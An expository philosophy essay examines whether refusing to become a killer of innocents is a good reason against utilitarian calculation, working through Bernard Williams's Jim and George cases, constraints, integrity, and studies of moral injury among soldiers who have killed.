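# Refusing to become a killer of innocents: moral identity as a reason against a utilitarian calculation

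## The question and two test cases

On almost any moral view, killing an innocent person is among the worst things someone can do. It is also bad when innocent people die, and worse when more of them do. These two thoughts usually lead to the same conduct, but they conflict when the only way to save several people is to kill one. Moral philosophers have studied such cases at length to find out what the prohibition on killing is based on.

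Some people who refuse to kill in such a situation say that they will not be killers of innocents. This reason does not depend on the number of lives at stake. It appeals to their *moral identity*, the moral commitments they regard as making them who they are. Philosophers disagree over whether it is a good reason, with critics suspecting vanity and defenders thinking it points to something that adding up lives leaves out. Those who accept the reason also disagree over what kind of reason it is.

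### Jim and the sixth victim

The best-known case comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. It appears in *Utilitarianism* (1973), a short book in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Williams attacks it. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally.

Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, arrives by accident in the central square of a small town, where soldiers have tied up twenty villagers against a wall. The captain explains that the villagers were chosen at random and that, after recent protests against the government, his man Pedro is about to kill them all as a warning to others. Because Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of killing one prisoner himself, after which the captain will let the other nineteen go. If Jim declines, Pedro will kill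 all twenty. Jim considers getting hold of a gun, but any such attempt would clearly get him and all the prisoners killed. The prisoners and the other villagers understand the offer and are begging him to accept.

For a utilitarian, the answer is easy. Jim should shoot, because one death is better than twenty. Williams thought this answer "probably right", but he denied that it is obviously right or that one can find it out just by asking the questions a utilitarian asks. His position allows that Jim's reluctance might rest on a good reason, even if saving nineteen lives outweighs it.

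Williams granted that examples like this one artificially narrow the choices and leave out how the person got into the situation. But the narrowing is useful because it rules out doubts about whether shooting one man would save anyone. If Jim refused because he did not trust the captain to release the other nineteen, he would be refusing on utilitarian grounds. Any reluctance that remains without such doubts must have another source.

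In the second case, five murderers are each about to kill a different innocent victim, and someone can stop all five murders only by killing a sixth innocent person. Chappell (2021), in *The Cost of Constraints*, takes the case from the philosopher Kieran Setiya and calls the outcome "Five Killings" if the person does nothing and "One Killing to Prevent Five" if he kills the sixth person. Chappell lets readers imagine how the sixth death stops the murderers, since the details do not matter. It does matter that nobody else is threatening the sixth person, who will live if left alone.

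Both cases set one death against many, and a utilitarian treats them alike, but they are very different for the people who may die. If Jim refuses, the prisoner he would have shot dies along with the other nineteen. Give or take a few minutes of life, Jim's accepting therefore leaves no prisoner worse off, and it saves the other nineteen. If he draws lots, each man goes from certain death to a nineteen-in-twenty chance of living, so it makes sense for all of them to beg him to accept. The sixth person has no such reason, because he goes from safety to certain death and only other people gain.

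The sixth person has a simple objection to being killed, which is that he would otherwise have lived. In Jim's case it is hard to find anyone with a comparable objection. Jim himself has the best claim to be worse off if he shoots, and even he would otherwise have to live with having let twenty men die. This makes the case useful for thinking about moral identity. If something still seems to count against shooting when the victims are asking Jim to do it, a natural place to look is his own relation to the act.

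The prisoner may still have some complaint. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has defended what he calls the Equal Wrongness Thesis, according to which, other things equal, the moral objection to killing a person is just as strong however little life the killing takes away. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2006, when it ruled against legislation that would have let the state shoot down hijacked passenger planes to stop terrorists using them as weapons. The court held that the passengers' lives had the same protection even though they would almost certainly have died soon anyway.

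Karhu, in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, argues that the Equal Wrongness Thesis leads to an absurd result. Killing someone a month before she would have died is as wrong as knocking her unconscious for that last month, which is as wrong as knocking her unconscious for a month in the middle of her life. On the thesis, killing someone with fifty good years ahead of her is then exactly as wrong as knocking someone unconscious for a month. If Karhu is right to reject the thesis on this ground, a prisoner with minutes left to live has very little complaint against being killed. Similarly, in a discussion of self-defence, McMahan (2018) denies that one can justify killing an innocent bystander as the lesser evil "unless, perhaps," the bystander would unavoidably die soon in any case.

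The begging does not quite amount to consent either. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, suggests that sacrificing one person to save several may not be objectionable at all if that person gives informed and uncoerced consent. The prisoners know what they are asking for, but they ask under threat of death and before any of them knows whom Jim will pick. The man he picks could change his mind. But the threat comes from the captain, not Jim, and refusing the prisoners' request would be an odd way to respect their freedom. The victim therefore still has some complaint, but a much weaker one than the sixth person has.

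Williams paired Jim with another character, George, for whom less is at stake. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and cannot find work. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he turns it down, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who would probably push the research along faster. By taking it, George would support his family and slow the research, and he would not himself be killing anybody. A utilitarian concludes that he should take it. Williams rejected that answer but accepted the utilitarian answer for Jim, so he cannot have meant the pair as two plain counterexamples to the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) makes the same point, that Williams cared at least as much about which considerations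 go into finding an answer as about the answer itself.

### The terms of the dispute

Utilitarianism is one form of *consequentialism*, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is. Consequentialists can disagree about what makes an outcome good. For example, a consequentialist might hold that a killing is worse than an accidental death even when the loss of well-being is the same, and that we should therefore ensure that as few killings as possible take place. This person would not be a utilitarian, but would also advise Jim to shoot.

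If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference in itself whether Jim or Pedro does the killing. Williams called the resulting doctrine *negative responsibility*, which holds that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Jim would then be just as responsible for twenty deaths if he refused as he would be for one death if he accepted.

People who reject consequentialism often believe in *constraints*. A constraint morally forbids an act even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, gives an example in which the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. A consequentialist who wants fewer killings says you should kill the third. Someone who accepts a constraint on killing says you must not, even though two people will then be killed instead of one. Many philosophers find this paradoxical.

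A constraint need not be absolute. Williams pointed out that one can reject consequentialism and still think that any kind of act would be right in some sufficiently awful situation. A constraint on killing might hold when five lives are at stake but not when a million are. It might also give way when the victim is about to die anyway, so someone who accepts constraints can agree with the utilitarian about Jim but disagree about the sixth person.

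Finally, a reason is *agent-relative* if it refers to the person who has it, and *agent-neutral* if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of phoning a friend. If Anna's reason to call is that it would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and she would have just as much reason to call a stranger if that produced as much happiness. If her reason is that the call would make *her* friend happy, it is agent-relative, because a full statement of the reason has to mention her.

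The philosopher Thomas Nagel turned this into a formal test. Write the reason as a general rule about any person *p*, and see whether *p* appears in the condition:

- If an act will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote it. (agent-neutral)
- If an act will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote it. (agent-relative)

"That there be fewer killings" is agent-neutral because it gives Jim, Pedro and the captain the same aim, while "that I not kill" is agent-relative because it gives each of them his own. The refusal to be a killer of innocents looks agent-relative, and philosophers usually describe constraints on killing as agent-relative too, though Dougherty argues that they need not.

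### What "I would be a killer of innocents" can mean

When Jim says that he would be a killer of innocents, he may be predicting how he will feel. The memory would torment him and perhaps damage his later life and the people close to him. A utilitarian can count this harm like any other and weigh it against the nineteen lives he would save by killing.

He may mean instead that shooting goes against what he lives by. Williams listed a hatred of killing among the things around which a person may build a life, and he used *commitments* for the projects and attitudes with which people most deeply identify. A man with this commitment will probably feel revulsion at the captain's offer. He objects to the killing itself, and he sees his revulsion as expressing a judgment that accepting would be wrong, not as just another unpleasant experience to avoid.

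A third possibility emphasizes the word "innocents": Jim would have wronged the man he shot. This wrong lies in what Jim owes the victim and does not depend on Jim's psychology, since a hired killer who feels nothing and has no commitments to betray still wrongs the people he kills. The choice of case matters most for this possibility, because the sixth person has a much stronger complaint than the prisoner.

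Or Jim may mean that he could no longer think well of himself. His concern is then with his *moral self-image*, his picture of his own moral character, which may be accurate or merely flattering. Hostile critics tend to interpret the refusal this way. Williams acknowledged that the charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness" against Jim has force. Chappell (2021), in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, imagines a bystander who urges someone else to push a man off a bridge to save five people, but won't do it himself because it would be wrong. Chappell suggests that people who think like this seem to make a fetish of their own moral purity.

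One way to separate these thoughts is to imagine a drug that Jim could take straight after the shooting. It would erase every memory of what he had done, and nobody would ever tell him. He would not suffer, and he would think as well of himself as before. If the drug removes his objection, he was worried about his feelings or his self-image. If he would still refuse to shoot, he objects because of the man he would kill, or because he would have killed him, whether or not he remembered it.

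The four thoughts usually occur together, and some depend on others. A person who has killed often suffers because he believes that he wronged someone or betrayed what he lived by, and he thinks less of himself for the same reason. His pain and loss of self-respect then follow from a moral judgment, so they cannot show that the judgment is correct. Someone who refuses to kill may have all four thoughts at once without knowing which one moves him.

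Whether he has a good reason to refuse depends on what the reason is. Saving nineteen lives matters more than sparing him many bad nights. It is much less clear that it matters more than avoiding a wrong to the person who dies, at least when that person would otherwise have lived, or that it can be weighed against the commitments that make up someone's life.

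## The harm to the person who kills, counted as a cost

If shooting a prisoner would torment Jim for the rest of his life, his unwillingness to become a killer of innocents could give him a utilitarian reason to refuse. The calculation has to include the harm to Jim, and whether that harm changes the answer depends on how large it is.

### The break-even sum

Suppose that *n* prisoners will die if Jim refuses, and that each death costs *L* years of life on average. Refusing then costs *nL*. Shooting costs *L* for the man Jim kills, plus *h*, the harm to Jim in the same units. Shooting is better when *L* + *h* is less than *nL*, or in other words when

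(*n* − 1)*L* > *h*

If each of the twenty prisoners has forty years left, the left-hand side is 19 × 40 = 760 life-years. Jim may also have about forty years left, and if the memory of the shooting made them all worthless to him, *h* would be 40. It could be somewhat higher, since some lives are worse than no life at all, but a utilitarian would tell Jim to refuse only if the shooting hurt him as much as nineteen deaths. Doubt about the captain's word adds little to the case for refusing. Even with *h* at 40, the calculation favors shooting if Jim thinks there is a better than one-in-nineteen chance that the captain will keep his word.

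The formula also covers the case of the sixth victim, with *n* as the number of people the murderers will kill, but it does not reflect that the sixth person would otherwise have lived.

| Who dies if the agent refuses | Life-years saved by killing one person | Harm to the killer that would tip the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty prisoners with forty years left each | 760 | Nineteen times the loss of his own forty years |
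| Five murder victims with forty years left each | 160 | Four times the loss of his own forty years |
| Two prisoners with forty years left each | 40 | The loss of all forty years |
| Two prisoners with five years left each | 5 | The loss of an eighth of his forty years |

*h* has to be the difference between how badly off Jim would be after shooting and how badly off he would be after refusing, since refusing would probably trouble him too. The calculation also has to include the harm to the other killers. If Jim refuses, Pedro will shoot twenty people, and if killing ruins the people who do it, it may ruin Pedro. In the second case, there are five murderers to consider. Unless these men can no longer be harmed in this way, the damage that killing does to killers is partly a reason for Jim to shoot.

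The harm to the killer could still decide some cases, such as those in the bottom rows of the table, where few lives are at stake or the victims have little time left. It could also decide George's case. Nobody can say how much he would slow down the research, or whether anyone would ever use the weapons. It is much more certain that he would spend every working day on something he thinks is evil. As Williams noted, George's feelings make up a larger share of what is at stake than Jim's do, and they are more like the other considerations, such as a salary and the strain on a family.

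The harm may also spread to others. If the job makes George miserable, his wife and children will suffer too, and a man who comes home violent after killing may hurt people who were never part of the original choice. In Jim's case, though, the harm would have to ruin about eighteen lives besides his own to outweigh the lives he would save by killing.

### Guilt that a utilitarian considers irrational

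Utilitarians often appeal to side effects when their theory seems to recommend something ugly. Williams called these "remoter effects", and in his half of Smart and Williams he argued that they would not change the utilitarian answer for Jim or George. His first objection was that people accept such effects on weak evidence because they lead to the respectable conclusion. For example, they accept that one particular lie makes people everywhere less disposed to tell the truth, which hardly anyone would otherwise believe.

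He then considered the effect on the agent. Suppose Jim shoots, and guilt cripples him afterwards because he thinks he did wrong. By utilitarian standards he did not, since nineteen men are alive who would otherwise be dead. His guilt is therefore a mistake, and a consistent utilitarian in his place would not feel it. Jim may not be a consistent utilitarian, and may feel guilty anyway. But a utilitarian can point out that his guilt is only one man's feelings even when counted in full, that it does no good, and that we should not encourage such feelings by giving them a lot of weight.

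Williams thought there was a strong argument for going further and giving such feelings no weight. He imagined a society with a small racial minority that does no particular harm, and a majority so prejudiced that it finds merely knowing the minority is there very disagreeable. If the majority is large and upset enough, a utilitarian who counts its discomfort may have to recommend removing the minority. The utilitarian could avoid this by adopting a rule to ignore discomfort that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. But Jim's guilt is discomfort of this kind, so the rule excludes it too.

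Even if Jim's guilt would be irrational, it is hard to accept that it should have no weight in the calculation. Suppose the captain doesn't care who fires the shot, and Jim has a travelling companion who would get over it in a week. Either way, the same prisoner would die and the other nineteen would go free, but Jim would suffer for forty years if he fired. Obviously the companion should fire. A utilitarian who gave Jim's guilt no weight would have to say that it makes no difference which of them does.

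Pain is real even if it rests on a moral mistake. In *PTSD Weaponized; a Theory of Moral Injury*, MacIntosh (2015) gives the example of someone who sees others desecrate the symbols of his religion. The shock can do him real psychological harm even if the religion is false. MacIntosh regards such injuries as objectively lesser harms than physical ones, and leaves open how to weigh them when the code behind them is mistaken. His view supports, at most, giving these harms less weight.

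The prejudiced majority seems different for reasons that do not apply to Jim. Its discomfort is hostility towards the people who would pay for relieving it, and a government that removes minorities whenever the majority is upset enough gives majorities a reason to stay upset. Jim's guilt comes from caring about the man he shot, and nobody can exploit it to get rid of anyone. A utilitarian could therefore discount the prejudice without discounting every painful feeling that involves a moral error. (A stricter utilitarian would count the prejudice as well and accept whatever followed.)

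A better argument for leaving guilt out is that counting it seems circular. Take the two prisoners with five years left each, and suppose that the guilt of shooting one would lose Jim ten years' worth of happiness. If we leave out the guilt, shooting is the better act, so the guilt is a mistake. If we count it, shooting is the worse act, so Jim has done wrong and his guilt is correct, but only because we counted it. Williams avoids this by settling what is rational on a "first round", before anyone adds the feelings.

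But the circle seems harmless as a matter of common sense. A man who is terrified of lifts is wrong to think that they are dangerous, but he may still be right to take the stairs, because the lift would give him a panic attack. Jim could likewise be right that he should not shoot, even if he is wrong about why. Guilt therefore belongs in the sum, but it counts for little against nineteen more deaths.

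The charge of squeamishness gets its force from that disproportion, but Williams thought the charge could accomplish very little. If Jim already regards his revulsion as merely an unpleasant experience, he has adopted the utilitarian point of view and hardly needs to be told that nineteen lives matter more. If instead his revulsion expresses a judgment that shooting would be wrong, calling it squeamish does not help him find out whether the judgment is true. The charge can make him ask whether he is serious and whether he is right, but it adds no consideration he had overlooked.

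Williams thought it unsettles people who are not utilitarians because our moral relation to the world consists partly of such feelings, and of a sense of what we can or cannot "live with". If we see these feelings purely as things that happen to us, outside our moral selves, he argued, we lose a sense of our moral identity and, "in the most literal way", our integrity. He then argued that utilitarianism also alienates people from their actions and commitments.

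This claim is too strong if it covers every moral feeling. Someone brought up to feel disgust at marriages between people of different races does well to treat the disgust as an unpleasant reflex and wait for it to fade, and he doesn't lose his moral identity by doing so. But he has first decided that the disgust is mistaken. Jim has not decided this about his revulsion at killing, and the utilitarian calculation counts how much the revulsion hurts him without considering whether it is mistaken.

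This makes harm to himself an odd reason for Jim to give for refusing. If he argues that he should refuse because shooting would make him suffer, he himself turns his moral objection into a prediction about how he will feel. Williams remarked that the prisoners rightly have no interest in Jim's integrity, and they have even less reason to accept his peace of mind as a justification for refusing.

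### What killing does to soldiers

Nobody has studied people in Jim's position. The nearest evidence comes from soldiers, and much of the recent work uses the idea of *moral injury*. The best-known definition, given by the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues in 2009, is lasting psychological, social or spiritual harm from doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate one's deeply held moral beliefs. Many soldiers have had such experiences. According to *Development of a Group Psychotherapy for Combat Veterans With Moral Injury* (2026), about 40 to 60 per cent of American combat infantry in Iraq and Afghanistan reported killing enemy combatants, and about 10 to 30 per cent reported killing noncombatants.

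*The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms* (Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues, 2010) draws on the screening records of 2,797 American soldiers back from Iraq. Forty per cent reported that they had killed someone in combat or had reason to believe that others had died because of their actions. To separate killing from other combat experiences, the researchers controlled for whether the soldiers had been wounded, had seen dead bodies or had watched someone being killed, as well as for age, education and similar factors.

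Soldiers who had killed still had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), drank more, were angrier and had more trouble in their relationships, but the differences were small. For PTSD symptoms, the standardized coefficient for killing was 0.07, which means that soldiers who had killed scored about a seventh of a standard deviation higher than the rest. The coefficient for the other combat experiences was 0.26. For anger, the coefficient for killing was 0.10, or roughly two points on a scale where soldiers' scores ranged from 0 to 56. The odds of relationship problems were 47 per cent higher for soldiers who had killed. Killing did not significantly predict depression.

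The psychologist Shira Maguen, who led this work, had earlier studied Vietnam veterans. UCSF (2009), where she taught, reported that the data came from a government study in the mid to late 1980s, so a decade or more had passed since these men served. With similar controls, those who had killed had more PTSD symptoms, functioned worse and behaved more violently. The violence matters to the utilitarian calculation because it harms other people.

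These studies looked at soldiers only after they had come home, so they could not rule out that men with earlier psychological problems were more likely to kill, or to say that they had. Khan, Campbell-Sills and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health*, partly addressed this problem by following 4,645 soldiers from before they left for Afghanistan until eight or nine months after their return. They controlled for earlier psychiatric disorders and for a fuller measure of combat. About 23 per cent of the soldiers said on their return that they were responsible for someone's death.

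Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between these soldiers and the others two to three months after they returned. At eight to nine months, those who reported a death had 1.42 times the others' odds of PTSD and 1.55 times their odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They were not significantly more likely to be depressed or to have trouble functioning at home and work. Soldiers who reported killing more than once did not do worse than those who reported killing once, which is a little surprising if killing itself causes the harm.

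This allows a very rough estimate of *h*. About 12 per cent of the whole group had PTSD at the last survey. If that were a soldier's risk without killing, multiplying the odds by 1.42 would raise it to about 16 per cent. Suppose, pessimistically, that PTSD halves the value of forty remaining years, a loss of 20 life-years. The extra 4 percentage points of risk then give an expected harm of about 0.8 life-years. Shooting a bound, unarmed man at close range must be far worse for the killer than most killing in battle, but even twenty times that harm would be only about 16 life-years.

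### Justified killings and what the data leave out

If guilt over a justified killing is irrational, people who think they were justified may not feel it. The surveys do not settle this, because researchers asked soldiers whom they had killed but not whether they thought it was right. The closest substitute is to look only at killings of enemy combatants. When Khan and colleagues did this, the odds of PTSD at eight to nine months were still 1.44 times as high. They also report a contrary finding from a study of 400 soldiers, in which poor mental health was associated with "unjust war events" and not with killing the enemy. But that study's measure of killing included shooting at the enemy, and its unjust events included witnessing brutality, so the two results are not directly comparable.

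LeardMann, Matsuno and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Combat Experiences With Suicide Attempts Among Active-Duty US Service Members*, followed 57,841 people for an average of 5.6 years. Those responsible for a noncombatant's death attempted suicide at 1.81 times the rate of others, after adjustment for mental health at the start. The figure for those responsible for an enemy combatant's death was 1.38, which was not statistically significant. Killing innocents is probably worse for the killer than killing combatants, but the evidence here is thin. Only 235 people attempted suicide, 14 of whom had reported being responsible for a noncombatant's death, and the margins of error for the two figures overlap widely. When the researchers added 26 people who died by suicide, the noncombatant figure fell to 1.64 and was no longer statistically significant.

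Individual accounts show more clearly that a good justification does not always protect people from guilt. The philosopher Nancy Sherman describes an American major in Baghdad who approved a replacement battery for an armoured vehicle after checking the manuals and consulting his maintenance team. The battery made the vehicle's gun malfunction, killing a young soldier. Carbonell (2014), in *Sacrifices of Self*, discusses the major as someone who did nothing wrong and still felt morally implicated. He suffered from this guilt whether or not it was fitting. MacIntosh suggests that choosing the lesser evil still imposes an evil on somebody, which goes against natural empathy and everything people learn about morality as children.

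All of these studies are correlational. In Khan and colleagues' sample, soldiers who reported being responsible for a death had seen much more combat than the others, and no questionnaire covers everything that happens in a firefight. The soldiers also judged their own responsibility. Some had pulled a trigger, while others may have given an order or only felt responsible. A soldier who is already depressed may be quicker to blame himself.

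The researchers compared soldiers who killed with soldiers who did not, and hardly any of the second group had refused to kill one person and then watched twenty die. This is the biggest gap in applying the evidence to Jim. Litz's definition includes failing to prevent a wrong, and such failures can do serious harm. LeardMann and colleagues mention a study of the Canadian forces that examined twelve kinds of traumatic event. After adjustment for mental health, the only one associated with attempted suicide was being in a life-threatening situation and unable to respond because of the rules of engagement. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* (2025), Swedish veterans who described morally challenging events often recalled being forbidden to help, and one wrote of "powerlessness and frustration" at Srebrenica. If refusing would haunt Jim as much as shooting, *h*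 is close to zero, and it could even be negative.

Most people who go through such events do not develop a moral injury. Of the 504 Swedish veterans who reported such an event, only 8 scored above the cutoff. For the few who do develop one, the harm can be severe. *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* (2025) classed 6 per cent of its sample of people in high-stress service jobs as probable cases. Almost two-thirds of these had recently thought about suicide, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. But these figures cover moral injury from any cause, not only killing, and researchers still measure it in different ways. Comșa (2026), in *Moral injury among military personnel*, reviewed 82 studies from the past decade and called for work on their methodological inconsistencies.

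Treatment may reduce the harm. Burkman, Gloria and colleagues (2022), in *Treatment for Moral Injury*, describe a therapy for veterans who have killed, many of whom believe they are "forever tainted" or deserve to suffer. Therapists challenge some of these beliefs but treat some of the guilt as accurate, and address that guilt through self-forgiveness and making amends. In a pilot trial with 33 veterans, those who received the therapy improved more than those on a waiting list. If the case for refusing rested only on this harm, better therapy would weaken it by making *h* smaller.

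### Sacrifices of self

So far *h* has stood for a loss of well-being. Carbonell argues that some of the damage people suffer for moral causes is of a different kind, which she calls a *sacrifice of self*. It can affect a person's identity (roughly, their personality and their idea of who they are) or their moral agency (their capacity to judge, choose and feel as a moral person).

One of her examples is William Queen, a federal agent who went undercover in a Californian motorcycle gang in the late 1990s. He had prepared himself for danger, but not for losing the ability to live as himself. He looked like a criminal even off duty, and he came to find "love, loyalty, [and] respect" among the men he was meant to arrest. Moral agency can also wear away more gradually. An agent who gets into bar fights to protect his cover grows used to violence and may then adjust his principles to excuse it,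 without ever thinking it through.

Carbonell denies that these are simply losses of well-being. A list of what is good for someone might include health, friendship and knowledge, but she thinks adding the person to that list would be confused. We need to know who the person is, she argues, before we can say what is good for them. What was good for Queen was not good for "Billy St. John", his false identity. As he lost track of the difference between the two, it became unclear whose well-being to measure.

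She anticipates the reply that this is hair-splitting, since everyone changes over time and we can still say whether their lives go well. Even if the reply is right, she says, the losses are still very hard to compare with what they achieve. Putting Queen's identity at 10 units and the crimes he prevented at 15 would not show that the second makes up for the first. She claims only that the two sides have no common unit, not that comparing them is impossible.

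This is a fair objection to the neatness of the break-even sum, and it matters most where the sum was already close, as in George's case. Years in the laboratory could wear down the scruples that made the older chemist want him there, until he advanced the research as fast as the other man would have. The damage to George's moral agency would then be a loss in itself and would also undo the benefit of his taking the job.

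Giving special importance to damage to a self does much less to justify Jim's refusal. Carbonell compares becoming a different person to death, because both involve losing the subject of a life, but she adds that death leaves no person behind. If damage to a self has special importance, so does the complete destruction of nineteen other selves if Jim refuses. She makes a similar point against the proposal that morality may never require people to give up their identity or agency. A soldier may risk her own autonomy to protect other people's, and a rule that always protected hers would favour one group of selves over another.

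Such a sacrifice could still support Jim's refusal without outweighing nineteen lives. Carbonell mainly asks how much morality can require of people, and many hold that it does not require a stranger to give up his life even to save nineteen others. If Jim would lose something comparable by shooting, he might be permitted to refuse even though the outcome would be worse. Utilitarianism rules out this kind of permission because it always requires the best outcome, but most other moral views allow it. However, the permission would depend only on how much Jim stood to lose, so he would have it equally if the captain had offered to free the prisoners in exchange for Jim's own life, without Jim having to kill anyone.

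## Integrity and the argument from commitments

A permission based on how much Jim would lose leaves out his objection to killing. Jim might say that his own loss is irrelevant. He hates killing and has always tried to live accordingly, and now a soldier wants him to shoot a bound man. Williams built his best-known argument against utilitarianism, the *integrity objection*, around commitments of this kind. It is easy to misread as an argument that Jim should refuse, but Williams did not draw that conclusion.

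### The argument in steps

The argument in Smart and Williams starts from the things people want, which Williams called their *projects*. Some are desires for food or for comforts for oneself and one's family, and others are tastes and hobbies. The deepest are commitments, such as Jim's hatred of killing. Williams thought that people could also be committed to a person, an institution, a career, or even "one's own genius, or the pursuit of danger".

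A utilitarian has good reason to welcome commitments. Hardly anyone becomes happy by pursuing happiness and nothing else, so people have to want other things before there is much happiness to maximise. Williams added that people with commitments might turn out to be happier than the rest, in the plain sense of being less likely to break down or kill themselves. The trouble starts when a commitment conflicts with the general good:

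1. People have commitments, and what they do is most fully their own when it flows from these commitments.
2. A utilitarian has to treat his own commitments as one possible source of satisfaction among everyone's.
3. How much satisfaction he can bring about depends on what other people are trying to do, so their projects, good or bad, determine what he must do.
4. He must therefore step aside from any commitment whenever the sum comes out against it.
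5. Stepping aside on these terms alienates him from his actions, which no longer flow from his own convictions.
6. Utilitarianism is therefore an attack on people's integrity.

Williams used "integrity" to mean wholeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him cites the word's Latin origin, which means untouched or not interfered with. On Williams's account, a utilitarian lacks this wholeness because he has become "a channel between the input of everyone's projects, including his own" and whatever decision is best overall. Williams objects that a utilitarian calculation can include a commitment only as a quantity of satisfaction or pain, so counting the pain of giving one up does not answer him.

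The utilitarian R. M. Hare read Williams's stories of Jim and George as counterexamples. *Against commitment* (Venkatesh, 2022) rejects this reading, as did Williams, who wrote in 1995 that if his stories had a resonance, it was "not the sound of a principle being dented by an intuition".

Williams objected to the way a utilitarian reaches the answer. Two men in Jim's position could both shoot but reach that decision differently. One fires because he calculates that killing one man will save nineteen others. The other finds the idea of killing the man almost impossible to accept, asks himself what this reaction means and whether it still holds when all the prisoners are about to die anyway, and decides that he has to shoot. Williams thought that a well-grounded decision begins, like the second man's, with an attempt to understand one's reactions and deepest projects. The first man has either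 ignored his or counted them as one more item in the calculation. If Williams is right, "I will not be a killer of innocents" deserves a kind of consideration that no utilitarian can give it, but a person who considers it that way may still decide to kill.

### Pedro's projects and Jim's responsibility

Step 3 depends on Williams's attack on negative responsibility. He traced this doctrine to an attractive and widely accepted idea about impartiality, that a benefit is not morally better just because it goes to *me*. Consequentialists extend the idea from who receives benefits and harms to who produces them, so that a killing is not worse just because *I* would be the one to do it. Williams admitted that this view can seem more serious and high-minded than the alternatives, but he thought its high-mindedness was part of what was wrong with it.

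If Jim refuses and twenty people die, their relatives can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented it. But Williams objects that Jim will not have made Pedro shoot anyone, and that the captain would be lying if he said Jim had left him no alternative. Pedro has his own intentions, and Jim's refusal only gives him the opportunity to carry them out. Williams thinks it is misleading to describe Jim as affecting the world through Pedro, and more revealing to ask how Pedro's projects affect Jim's decision.

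Williams was careful not to rest the argument on the difference between doing something and letting it happen. He considered that difference important but too unclear to settle very hard cases. He also didn't think Jim could dismiss the prisoners as none of his business.

On any sensible moral view, other people's plans affect what we ought to do. Someone who learns that his neighbour is planning a murder should call the police, even if it means missing the opening night of a play he has spent years writing. Utilitarianism is peculiar in setting no limit to this. Anyone who can threaten a large enough disaster can dictate what a utilitarian does with his life. The utilitarian could adopt a policy of ignoring threats so as not to encourage them, but this would be little help to Jim, since the captain was not expecting him and has nothing to gain from his answer.

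Still, Pedro's projects explain less of Jim's difficulty than Williams suggests. Suppose that twenty people are trapped in a flooding cave and one of them is stuck in the only way out. Jim, standing outside, can save the other nineteen only by killing him. If Jim does nothing, all twenty will drown. Nobody's wicked plans caused this, yet killing the man in the cave seems about as hard as shooting the prisoner. In both cases, Jim recoils from having to kill someone.

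Williams came close to this point when he asked how far an objection to killing people simply *is* an objection to their being killed, but he left the question open. If Jim objects to killing because he objects to people being killed, shooting one prisoner to save nineteen serves his commitment. He would not be stepping aside from it, so step 5 would not apply to him. The argument applies to Jim only if his commitment is specifically that *he* should not kill.

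One could say the same about George, whose opposition to chemical and biological weapons might be a reason to take the job and slow the research down. But Williams thought it was "not hard to see" that George should turn the job down. George would have to act against his commitment every working day, whereas Jim would shoot once, under pressure, and could then go back to a life in which he kills nobody. The people George could save are also hypothetical, while those Jim could save are standing in front of him. Williams thought anyone discussing Jim's case fully would have to ask how much this matters.

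### Can a utilitarian have integrity?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity*, the most influential reply to Williams has been that a convinced utilitarian in George's place would be acting on the conviction that matters most to him by taking the job. If George is not a utilitarian and someone talks him into acting like one, he may well lose his integrity, but so would a utilitarian talked into refusing. Neither loss is an argument against utilitarianism.

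Sarah Conly, in *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (1983), also denied that utilitarianism destroys the integrity of the people who live by it. Every morality sometimes requires people to give up things they care about, and someone who does so because he believes it is right does not usually lose his integrity. He may even become clearer about what he stands for.

Williams's partial answer was that the utilitarian project would be "vacuous" if nobody had any other projects for it to work on. This is a reason to hope that not everyone is a single-minded utilitarian, but it does not show that George could not be one. Venkatesh doubts even that the project would be vacuous, since people get well-being from many things besides commitments. A utilitarian in a world without commitments could still make sure that everyone had enough to eat.

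Step 5 is therefore not true of everyone. It may be true of most people, whose commitments are to their families, their work and a few moral convictions, and perhaps of Jim. But the argument gives Jim no reason to prefer his own convictions to the utilitarian's. If he became a sincere utilitarian on the way to the square, his integrity would be a reason to shoot.

Other philosophers concede the objection and revise the theory. Samuel Scheffler, for example, would allow people to give extra weight to their own projects, so that they need not always bring about the best outcome. But even if shooting ruined the rest of Jim's life, he would have to give that loss nineteen times its normal weight to justify refusing. Someone allowed to do that could also let a stranger die who had forty years left to live, to avoid losing just over two years of his own life. The revision also still treats Jim's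 commitment as a quantity, which was Williams's original complaint.

### Integrity and real obligations

Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, asks what integrity must be like to be valuable. A man might build his whole life around the belief that he owes strangers nothing. His actions and convictions would be perfectly consistent, but it is hard to see what would be good about that consistency. Ashford therefore defends what she calls *objective integrity*, which requires a person to have a firm grasp of his real moral obligations.

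She then argues that in the present state of the world these obligations are extremely demanding on any plausible moral view, including Williams's own. There are always people in mortal danger whom the relatively well-off could help, which she calls a "constant emergency situation". If utilitarians must often set aside their projects, so must everyone else. Williams later wrote that we should be more concerned about people who suffer far away. A reply to Ashford, *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness*, disputes the comparison between rescuing a particular person on the spot and helping humanity in general. Jim cannot use this reply, because the prisoners he could save are particular people on the spot.

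On Ashford's account, Jim cannot appeal to integrity until he knows what he ought to do. If he ought to shoot, integrity requires him to shoot. This keeps integrity from excusing bad behaviour, but it also means integrity cannot be a separate reason for refusing.

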